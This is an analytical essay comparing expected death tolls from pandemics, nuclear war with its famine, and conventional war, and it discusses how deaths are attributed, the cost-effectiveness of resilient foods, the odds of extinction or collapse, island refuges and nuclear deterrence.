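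A 2022 law required the US government to assess global catastrophic risks, and RAND, an American research organisation, published the assessment in 2024. Henry Willis and colleagues covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, climate change, nuclear conflict and AI, and judged that the risk from the last four was growing. They discussed the likelihood, consequences and quality of evidence for each hazard, without using a single number to compare them. This avoids much false precision, but it can't show whether famine kills more people in expectation than disease. Famine is not on RAND's list because it would be a consequence of several of the hazards, including asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, which could all cause it by blocking sunlight.

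### How often do extreme epidemics happen?

Epidemics have a long record, so researchers can estimate their frequency without relying on forecasters. In a 2021 paper, Marco Marani and colleagues compiled epidemics since 1600 and gave each one an intensity:

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

Epidemic intensities follow a curve much like the one Clauset found for wars. In its upper part, the chance of an epidemic at least x times as intense falls as x^(−0.71), so one ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. For battle deaths the exponent was −0.53. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, a chance of 0.25% a year or roughly 17% between 2025 and 2100. Over the past four centuries the yearly chance varied between 0.27% and 1.9%. They warn that the current chance could triple in the coming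 decades as people come into more contact with animal diseases.

Because both exponents are below 1, the average toll has no fixed value and keeps growing as the curve extends to larger events. Calculating an average therefore means choosing a maximum toll. Raising that maximum tenfold roughly triples the average toll of a war and doubles that of an epidemic.

If the 1918 influenza killed 50 million people, a pandemic that killed the same share of humanity today would kill about 230 million. If the tolls of epidemics at least that large follow Marani's curve, and no epidemic could kill more than ten times that many people, they would kill about 1.6 million people a year on average. If the curve extended to human extinction, the average would be 2.7 million. These estimates are rough because the curve describes intensity, not total deaths, and much of the record predates vaccines and antibiotics.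 They also exclude engineered pathogens.

A different Lancet Commission, on investing in health, got a similar result, estimating that pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year over the long run (Anderson 2024, *World Can Halve Premature Deaths by 2050, Lancet Commission Reports*). It put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, with more than 25 million deaths, at 23% within ten years and 48% within 25 (Joi 2024, *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*). Both probabilities correspond to about a 2.6% chance each year.

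If every such pandemic killed exactly 25 million people, the average would be only 0.65 million deaths a year. An average of 2.5 million a year requires a mean toll of nearly 100 million per pandemic, unless smaller pandemics contribute a lot. Most expected pandemic deaths therefore come from events worse than COVID-19, just as most expected deaths from nuclear famine come from a few very large wars.

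| Threat | Estimate | Deaths a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine after nuclear war | 10–57 million before 2050 | 0.4–2.2 million | Expected value |
| Nuclear war, including famine | 133 million, 2025–2100 | 1.8 million | Difference between two expected values |
| Conventional wars | 81 million, 2025–2100 | 1.1 million | Forecast total |
| Pandemics | Long-run average | 2.5 million | Expected value |

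The figure for conventional wars comes from the Lancet Commission, as Cribb reports it, and most of the deaths would be in Africa. That figure is more than four times the 250,000 direct and indirect deaths a year that *The Many Victims of War* estimated for 2004 to 2007. The Commission must therefore expect much deadlier wars than in those years, or count indirect deaths much more broadly.

Pandemics have the highest average, but the margin means little because estimates for nuclear famine alone differ by a factor of nearly six. The true value could also fall outside that range, given the dispute over soot. Pandemics and nuclear war both seem to have expected tolls of around one or two million deaths a year, and the toll of conventional war could be as high.

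### Deaths or years of healthy life

DALYs add two things together:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability, weighted by severity

Researchers weight each death by the remaining years of life that a standard life table gives for that age, so a child's death counts for far more than a pensioner's.

Counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead of deaths can reverse the ranking of pandemics and nuclear conflict. COVID-19 killed mostly older people, and its 25 million deaths accounted for about 500 million DALYs, or 20 per death, compared with 70 per death for nuclear conflict. At 2.5 million deaths a year, pandemics would kill 190 million people between 2025 and 2100, more than the 133 million for nuclear conflict. But if each pandemic death accounted for 20 DALYs, the total would be 3.8 billion DALYs, less than half the 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict.

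The order reverses again if future pandemics kill younger people. The 1918 influenza killed many adults between 20 and 40. If the average victim lost 55 years, the 190 million deaths would amount to 10.5 billion DALYs. Neither order is secure, partly because the comparison is between a total loss and an avoidable one.

Seventy DALYs per death is high. In a standard life table, a death at 18 or 19 causes roughly that loss, whereas the median person alive today is about 31. Famine's many deaths among young children, as in Somalia, or the added DALYs from survivors' illnesses could explain part of the difference.

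The comparison also depends on whether a year in the distant future counts as much as a year now. The first Global Burden of Disease study discounted future years by 3% a year, but later studies in the series dropped the practice. At that rate, a loss of 70 years counts as 29 and a loss of 20 counts as 15, so a death in a nuclear war would count about twice as much as a COVID-19 death instead of 3.5 times as much.

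People can understand death counts and check them against records. DALYs are better for comparing threats such as obesity, which does much of its harm through disability. Neither measure counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

### One set of deaths, filed three ways

The Commission's list of 17 threats includes famine only as part of nuclear conflict. That is a choice about classification, and historical totals depend on the same kind of choice. Stephen Devereux, a specialist on famine, estimated that famines killed more than 70 million people in the twentieth century, but his total includes famines caused by wars, and a death toll for war would include many of the same people.

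Five of the century's largest disasters show how much this matters. The figures are rounded historical estimates, and some are very uncertain. Published tolls for the Chinese famine range from about 15 million to more than 40 million.

| Disaster | Deaths (millions) | What killed them | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the First World War | 9 | Mostly violence | War |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 50 | Infection | Disputed |
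| Violence in the Second World War | 40 | Violence | War |
| Hunger in the Second World War | 20 | Hunger and related disease | War |
| Chinese famine, 1959–61 | 30 | Hunger and related disease | Government policy |

Deaths can be sorted by final cause, which is what killed each person, or by first cause, which is the event that began the chain leading to the death.

| Way of filing the same 149 million deaths | War | Famine | Epidemic |
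|---|---|---|---|
| By final cause | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| By first cause, with influenza as a separate event | 69 | 30 | 50 |
| By first cause, with influenza charged to the war | 119 | 30 | 0 |

War, famine and epidemics each account for about the same number of deaths when deaths are counted by final cause. When they are counted by first cause, war kills the most people by a wide margin, and it accounts for four-fifths of the deaths if the influenza is attributed to it. Using the low estimate of 17 million influenza deaths would put epidemics last in all three rows.

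A table that allows one cause per death tends to undercount famine, because famine falls between the first cause and the medical cause of death. Something nearly always causes a famine, so a rule that consistently counts first causes should move the 30 million Chinese deaths from famine to government policy, which leaves famine with none. A strict medical rule also lowers the famine total, because most famine victims die of infections. If half of the 50 million hunger deaths were counted as infections instead, famine would drop to 25 million and epidemics would rise to 75 million.

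Death certificates come closer to the medical rule, because the World Health Organization asks doctors for the underlying cause, meaning the illness or injury that started the sequence ending in death. A soldier who dies of an infected gunshot wound therefore counts as a war death, while a child who dies of measles in a displacement camp counts as a measles death. *No health without peace* (2026), an editorial in *The Lancet*, criticizes people for too often treating conflict as an "externality of health". Statistics that assign one cause to each death do the same, because they mainly attribute deaths from wounds to war.

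The Lancet Commission classifies some deaths by the event that led to them and others by what directly killed people. It puts nuclear famine under nuclear conflict. An epidemic that someone creates with the help of AI goes under malicious AI, while a natural one goes under pandemics. A child who starves in a conventional war could fall under conventional conflict, childhood malnutrition or the collapse of health aid. The Commission calculated each threat separately, so the same death can count towards several of them. Dockrill warns that the totals therefore can't be added together.

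That kind of overlap differs from competing mortality because it arises when preventing any one of several causes would have saved the same person. Suppose 1,000 children die of measles in camps, and 900 would have lived without the war, 800 with enough food and 950 with vaccines. Each number is a correct count of the deaths that one change would have prevented, but they add up to 2,650 for only 1,000 deaths.

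The simplest way to compare deaths from hunger with deaths from weapons is to record both the underlying cause of each death, such as war, and the immediate cause, such as hunger. In a table of these causes, the 20 million people who starved in the Second World War appear once, in the row for war and the column for hunger. The row total gives all deaths from war, and the column total gives all deaths from hunger.

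## Does counting indirect deaths change which risks should come first?

Counting famine deaths moves nuclear war much closer to pandemics as a threat to people alive today. If a large nuclear war directly killed 100 million people and a smaller one killed 5 million, Metaculus' forecasts would imply about 3.7 million expected direct deaths before 2050, or roughly 150,000 a year. Pandemics kill about 16 times as many people a year on long-run average. Adding 10 to 57 million expected famine deaths over the same period raises the nuclear figure to between 0.55 and 2.4 million a year, or between about a fifth of the pandemic average and nearly the same as it.

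The comparison with conventional war changes less, because conventional wars cause indirect deaths too. *The Many Victims of War* estimated about 52,000 direct deaths a year in 2004–07, and at least 250,000 a year with indirect deaths included. The expected toll of nuclear war is about three times that of conventional war when only direct deaths are counted, and two to ten times when indirect deaths are included for both. More recent years have been deadlier than 2004–07, which narrows the gap.

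Whether a higher death toll should raise a risk's priority depends on the aim. For saving as many lives as possible, the priority depends on the expected number of deaths and the cost of preventing them. If the aim is to protect the long-term future, the main question is whether humanity could die out or fail to recover, and the death toll matters mostly as evidence of how likely that is.

### Saving lives in countries that are not at war

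In the simulated India–Pakistan war that produces 16 Tg of soot, about half of the people without food live in China and none live in the two countries at war. The direct deaths would occur mainly in India and Pakistan, but the famine would give China a strong reason to help keep the peace between them. A government that counts only its own citizens has too little reason to prevent a war whose victims mostly live elsewhere.

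Most of those countries can do little about other countries' warheads, but they can build up food stores, plan rationing and agree with exporters in advance to keep trading. Preventing famine deaths is the only reason for these preparations, since food reserves don't protect anyone from blast. Counting famine deaths also makes preventing nuclear war about 4 to 16 times as valuable as it would be if only direct deaths counted.

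The size of a risk is still a poor guide to where money does the most good, because that depends on the cost of saving each life. For example, pandemics could kill more people than nuclear war, yet an extra million dollars might save more lives from famine than from pandemics. The reverse could also be true.

### What does it cost to save a life by preparing for famine?

The lowest published costs come from Denkenberger and Pearce's *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (2016). They considered any disaster that cuts the world's food production by about 10%, including a regional nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption and bad weather in several farming regions at once. They estimated a 0.3% to 3% chance of such a disaster each year, with an average toll of 500 million deaths. They then assumed probabilities that new foods would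 feed everyone after different amounts of preparation.

| Preparation | Cost | Assumed chance of feeding everyone | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.1–1% | – |
| An international plan | $1–30 million | 1–10% | $0.30–300 |
| Adding research | $10–100 million | 3–30% | $0.30–400 |
| Adding development outside the laboratory | $10–100 million | 7–70% | $0.20–400 |
| Adding mass training | $10–100 billion | 9–90% | $200–700,000 |

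Rough averages give a 1% yearly chance of 500 million deaths, or 5 million expected deaths a year. A plan that raises the chance of feeding everyone from 0.4% to 3.8% would save an expected 170,000 lives a year, or about 1.9 million over 11 years. If the plan costs $5 million, that is less than $3 a life. Denkenberger and Pearce compare their results with about $3,000 a life for the best charities working in poor countries.

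The assumed chances of success are the weakest part of the calculation. Denkenberger and Pearce had no data for them, so they chose wide ranges. They also assumed that each stage of preparation would add at least one percentage point to the chance of success, which excluded the possibility that a plan was nearly useless. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that adequate diets from resilient foods look technically achievable, but that is a much weaker claim than saying governments and companies have a 7% to 70% chance of producing enough for everyone in time.

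The death toll is also doubtful. The upper end of the range, 2 billion deaths, matches IPPNW's estimate of the number of people at risk of hunger, most of whom might survive. Xia and colleagues find that if trade continues, only 4 to 17 million people would be without food after the smallest war, which cuts crop calories by 7%. If 17 million people died instead of 500 million, a plan's cost per life saved would rise from $3 to about $80 in the rough calculation, and to nearly $9,000 at the top of the published range.

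Grilo repeated the calculation for nuclear war alone, using 496,000 expected famine deaths a year from cooling. With a 26.3% chance of success and an effect lasting 22.5 years, the programme would save 2.9 million expected lives. Grilo counted each as 0.825 of a life, because GiveWell, a charity evaluator, bases its figures on young children, who have more years ahead of them. That gives 2.4 million lives for $69.4 million in planning, research and development, or $28.70 each.

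Grilo thinks that figure is far too optimistic and guesses that a dollar would achieve only about a hundredth as much. Saving a life would then cost about $2,900, similar to the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell's top charities need. One reason for caution is that when a cause looks exceptionally cheap after a brief study, it is usually partly because of errors in its favour. Grilo says further evidence could easily change the hundredfold reduction.

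Replacing Grilo's 496,000 deaths a year with the top of the plausible range, 2.2 million, would cut the estimated cost of saving a life to about a quarter. The uncertainty about whether preparation would work is larger, at a factor of 100, so better evidence on new foods would improve the cost estimate more than better evidence on soot.

Spending a few tens of millions of dollars on plans and pilot plants still looks worthwhile. Even at $2,900 per life saved, it would compete with good charities, and it would show whether the foods work. The plans and plants would also help after a large volcanic eruption or a run of failed harvests. Denkenberger and Pearce cite a yearly chance of about 1% that extreme weather destroys a tenth of the world's harvest, compared with about 0.2% for an accidental full-scale nuclear war. There is not yet a similar case for mass training. Denkenberger and Pearce's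 middle estimate for training is $6,000 per life saved, and Grilo gets $9,620 for the whole package with training, before any hundredfold cut.

Rich countries could justify spending more per life saved to protect their own people. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) assumes a 0.3% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States, which gives a 0.06% yearly chance of both. Its upper limit for the cost of saving a life is $20,000, while Americans typically spend millions of dollars to save one American life.

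### Why 99% and 100% are so different

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much bigger, because the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent all the lives and achievements still to come.

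If we count only people alive now, a war that kills 99% of the world's 8 billion people causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 80 million. But if the survivors recovered and about 130 million babies were born each year, as now, 130 trillion people would be born over the next million years. Parfit's argument that extinction would be far worse than a war that killed 99% of people depends on counting those lives. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* also uses this argument to explain why recovery matters.

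Many philosophers reject that step because they think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that never being born harms nobody. On that view, the deaths of the final 1% matter about as much as any other 80 million deaths, and protecting the long-term future adds little to the aim of saving lives. The argument also depends on future lives being good on the whole.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that nuclear war and climate change each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and AI that doesn't share human values at 1 in 10. These are his personal judgements. They cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction; the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* lists such collapse among Ord's three main types of existential catastrophe.

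### From famine to existential risk

Famine estimates often appear in an argument of roughly this form:

1. A large nuclear war would kill far more people by famine than by blast, fire and radiation.
2. Such a war has a fair chance of happening.
3. A disaster that killed billions of people would have a good chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse.
4. Therefore nuclear war is one of the leading existential risks.

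The claim about famine is well supported for the largest war, where even a tenth of the predicted soot could leave more than 900 million people without food. The evidence is much weaker for small wars. Forecasters put the chance of a large war in the next two decades or so at roughly 1% to 5%, which is high enough to take seriously.

The argument fails at the step from billions of deaths to extinction or permanent collapse. At the 2.6% rate, the chance of a large war over a century would be about 10%, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war implies that about one large war in a hundred would be an existential catastrophe. That share would have to be a third for nuclear war to match Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, and nearly all to match his figure for AI. A high famine toll doesn't show that the share is anywhere near that large, because a famine that leaves a billion survivors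 is very far from extinction.

### Could the survivors die out?

Rodriguez, whose estimate of the famine toll is among the highest, later asked how likely survivors would be to die out within about a generation. Rodriguez judged extinction "exceedingly unlikely" if a disaster killed 50% of people, "very unlikely" if something like a nuclear winter killed 90%, and "fairly unlikely" if a disaster killed 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people. In the analysis, extinction became more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

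Survivors would have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, in which shops, grain stores and abandoned goods could keep a smaller population alive for a year to a decade while people learned to farm and fish. Probably one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Rodriguez also looked at evidence on the other side. The Franklin expedition's trained and well-supplied crew of more than 100 slowly died in the Arctic while local Inuit lived there by hunting, which shows that ignorance of an environment can kill people even where food exists.

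The other part of the argument is arithmetic. Survivors would be spread over many places, and a population of perhaps 100 to 1,000 could be enough to repopulate the Earth. If each group has a probability p of dying out, independently of the others, then the chance that all n groups die out is:

P(extinction) = pⁿ

With 8 million survivors and a very pessimistic 99% chance that any given group dies out, the result depends on how people are grouped.

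| How 8 million survivors live | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

The chance of extinction is high in the bottom row only because it relies on the 99% figure, which is very implausible there. That figure would mean that a million people in one place nearly always failed to leave a viable population.

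The formula is least reliable when disasters hit every group at once, and Rodriguez notes that such disasters would make extinction more likely than the table indicates. If a single shock had a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. A nuclear winter is partly that kind of shock, but it spares some regions. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues model, the food left in the worst years could still support roughly 740 million people. That number would have to fall about 9,000-fold to reach 80,000.

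Rodriguez called the work a first step, and parts of it rely on popular books and interviews. But only an enormous error in it could make famine alone a likely cause of extinction. Grilo reaches a similar conclusion from a much milder famine estimate, putting the chance that cooling kills half of humanity before 2050 at about 1 in 300,000. That figure is surely too low, as Grilo acknowledges, because it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

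Some scholars, including Deudney (2024) in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, still think a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct. Nobody can rule that out, since a war could also involve engineered diseases or set off disasters that no model includes. The extinction risk would then come more from those diseases and disasters than from the famine.

### Would an industrial society survive somewhere?

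Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, looked for places where a modern society might last. They reduced each island country's normal food production by the losses predicted in Xia and colleagues' model, then identified the countries that would still have at least 2,200 kcal per person per day. With 150 Tg of soot, five of 38 did: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

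Australia had by far the largest surplus. In the first version of the study, it still produced 9,483 kcal per person a day, enough to feed another 85 million people. New Zealand could feed about 4 million more, and its normal dairy exports alone would cover 142% of its people's calories. Boyd and Wilson revised some of the numbers before final publication. All the numbers depend on one crop model, which gives some odd results for individual countries.

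An industrial society needs more than food to keep going. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, having closed its only refinery, and moves nearly all its food by road. It also imports tyres, lubricants, electronics and many spare parts, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. If trade stopped, fuel would run out, machines would gradually fail, and the country could end up with something like eighteenth-century farming.

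That directly challenges Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand would not come through with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson make the stronger case about the danger, because Ord's view needs an explanation of where New Zealand would get its diesel. But they show how New Zealand could lose its industry, not that it probably would. Ships might still come from Australia, which has a large energy surplus and far more manufacturing. However, Australia is an American ally, and an enemy might attack the intelligence bases there.

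*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on seven kinds of global disaster and found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did best, though it too would need trade and international cooperation. Isolation helps against a pandemic but cuts a country off from spare parts, so a good refuge from one disaster may be a poor refuge from another. The paper's conclusions about particular countries are meant as illustrations, because they are based partly on how often the literature mentioned each place.

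The best preparation therefore differs between the two aims. Food planning that aims to save the most lives should concentrate on populous countries such as India and China. For protecting the long-term future, it may matter more that Australia and New Zealand can run tractors, power stations and ports without imports. Boyd and Wilson suggest an inexpensive test in which government agencies and companies simulate the complete loss of imported fuel and parts. The results would provide some of the missing evidence on whether industry could survive.

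### Could collapse be permanent?

If no industrial society survived, people would have to rebuild one. Jehn (2024) reviews research on population declines in early societies, most of which took 100 to 500 years to reverse, though the longest took about 2,000. Societies that had suffered frequent declines recovered faster, so modern civilisation, which has experienced almost none, may recover more slowly.

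Even 2,000 years is a short delay compared with the million years or more that people concerned with the distant future consider. It would be catastrophic for everyone who lived through it, but not permanent. Past collapses are still weak evidence that the world would recover, because they were regional. No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population, and people recovering from earlier disasters could usually trade with neighbours or learn from them.

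The most specific reason to fear permanent collapse is a lack of fuel. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers a disaster that kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. Machines, buildings and libraries would survive, along with some engineers and farmers. MacAskill thinks the survivors would probably industrialise again, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarises the book. But people have already burned much of the easily accessible coal, and industrialising without it would be very hard. Leaving accessible coal in the ground would therefore make recovery easier.

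Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, considers extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely after a catastrophe, though impossible to rule out. Belfield worries more about which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. A war that destroyed most democracies could have a lasting effect even if industry fully recovered. That possibility deserves more study than it has had, but we can learn little about it from the number of famine deaths, because it depends on where people die and who governs the survivors.

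In *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) concluded with at least 84% confidence that spending on resilient foods does more for the long-term future than spending on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Grilo disagrees and doubts that preventing famine is a competitive way to influence the far future. The 84% depends on inputs from a survey and a model, including an estimate of how much a famine would damage humanity's prospects. Nobody has good evidence for that estimate, so the confidence is hard to accept.

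Part of their disagreement comes from how severe they expect famine to be. Grilo assumes that the value of saving a life is inversely proportional to the surviving population. In Grilo's model, a 99th-percentile famine kills 26% of people, compared with 2% in the median famine. Saving a life in the more severe famine matters 1.33 times as much, but that famine is about 60 times less likely, so saving lives in ordinary famines matters more overall. In Rodriguez's older model, a 90th-percentile famine kills 99.3% of people. Saving a life there matters about 31 times as much as in the median famine, and such a famine is only 16 times less likely, so very severe famines count for more.

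A nuclear war could also raise other risks, by destroying cooperation or speeding up the development of biological weapons. Ord estimated that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to total existential risk this century, over ten times the figure for nuclear war. This is a better reason to treat war as a priority for the long-term future, but it doesn't depend on famine.

### Do famine estimates help deterrence or disarmament?

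High famine estimates could strengthen nuclear deterrence, the threat to use nuclear weapons so that others won't attack. If smoke from the enemy's burning cities would starve the attacker's own people, a first strike would be suicidal even without retaliation. In 1985 the US Department of Defense told Congress that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including deterrence and research on missile defence.

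The same estimates make the threat of retaliation less credible. A leader who expects retaliation to starve their own country may decide not to retaliate, and an enemy who knows this may take more risks with conventional forces. The estimates could also do harm if only one side believed them. In a 2023 survey, Paul Ingram of Cambridge University found that support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among Americans and 13% lower among Britons who had first seen information about nuclear winter. Public opinion may restrain governments, but a survey cannot show what a president would do with minutes to decide.

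Another argument supports smaller arsenals without requiring complete disarmament. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of whether people could safely eat tree leaves after a catastrophe, describes a "pragmatic limit" on the number of weapons, above which the physical effects of using them would harm the country that fired them. Pearce and Denkenberger set this limit at 100 weapons in 2018. That number depends heavily on assumptions about soot, and if the Los Alamos team is right, 100 small weapons would hardly cool the world.

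Campaigners for disarmament put more weight on countries that would take no part in a war. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the UN scientific panel, and 144 countries voted for it in November 2024. The United States, India and Pakistan were among those that abstained. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), a supporter argued that the panel would matter most to countries that have never studied nuclear war and would be "innocent bystanders" in one. This is a good argument because citizens of those countries could make up most of the dead.

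Reaching Critical Will also claims that the opposition of France, Russia and Britain shows they know how devastating their weapons are, but a government might oppose a study because it expects a political document or disagrees with the soot models. Better estimates don't automatically lead to disarmament either, as the Pentagon's response in 1985 showed. The Loop's *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?* makes the more modest case that NATO's policy towards Russia should take a possible famine into account even if it is unlikely, and anyone who weighs risks by expected deaths should agree.

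Overstating the death toll could harm the campaigners' own cause. Luke Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, writes of more than five billion casualties in a full-scale nuclear war, treating a model's count of people without food as a count of casualties. *Ending Nuclear Weapons, Before They End Us* (2025), an editorial by editors of several medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *British Medical Journal*, has a title that suggests an outcome the famine research doesn't support. If new measurements showed that cities produce far less soot than the models assume, opponents could use the correction to dismiss the whole subject.

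The case against using nuclear weapons doesn't depend on the highest death estimates. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) point out that even a few tens of weapons could devastate nations, and the smallest simulated war, with 100 small bombs, would kill about 27 million people directly. Estimates of direct deaths rest on much firmer evidence than estimates of famine.

Preparing for famine could make leaders more willing to fight if they thought their people would be fed. Denkenberger and colleagues considered this for a full-scale war and guessed, as Grilo reports, that it would lower the long-term value of preparation by 4% at most. This guess is plausible, since a plan to grow emergency food such as seaweed seems unlikely to persuade a government to start a nuclear war. A government that publicised its food stores as proof that it could win would be more worrying, but sharing plans and stores with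 other countries would make that claim less convincing.
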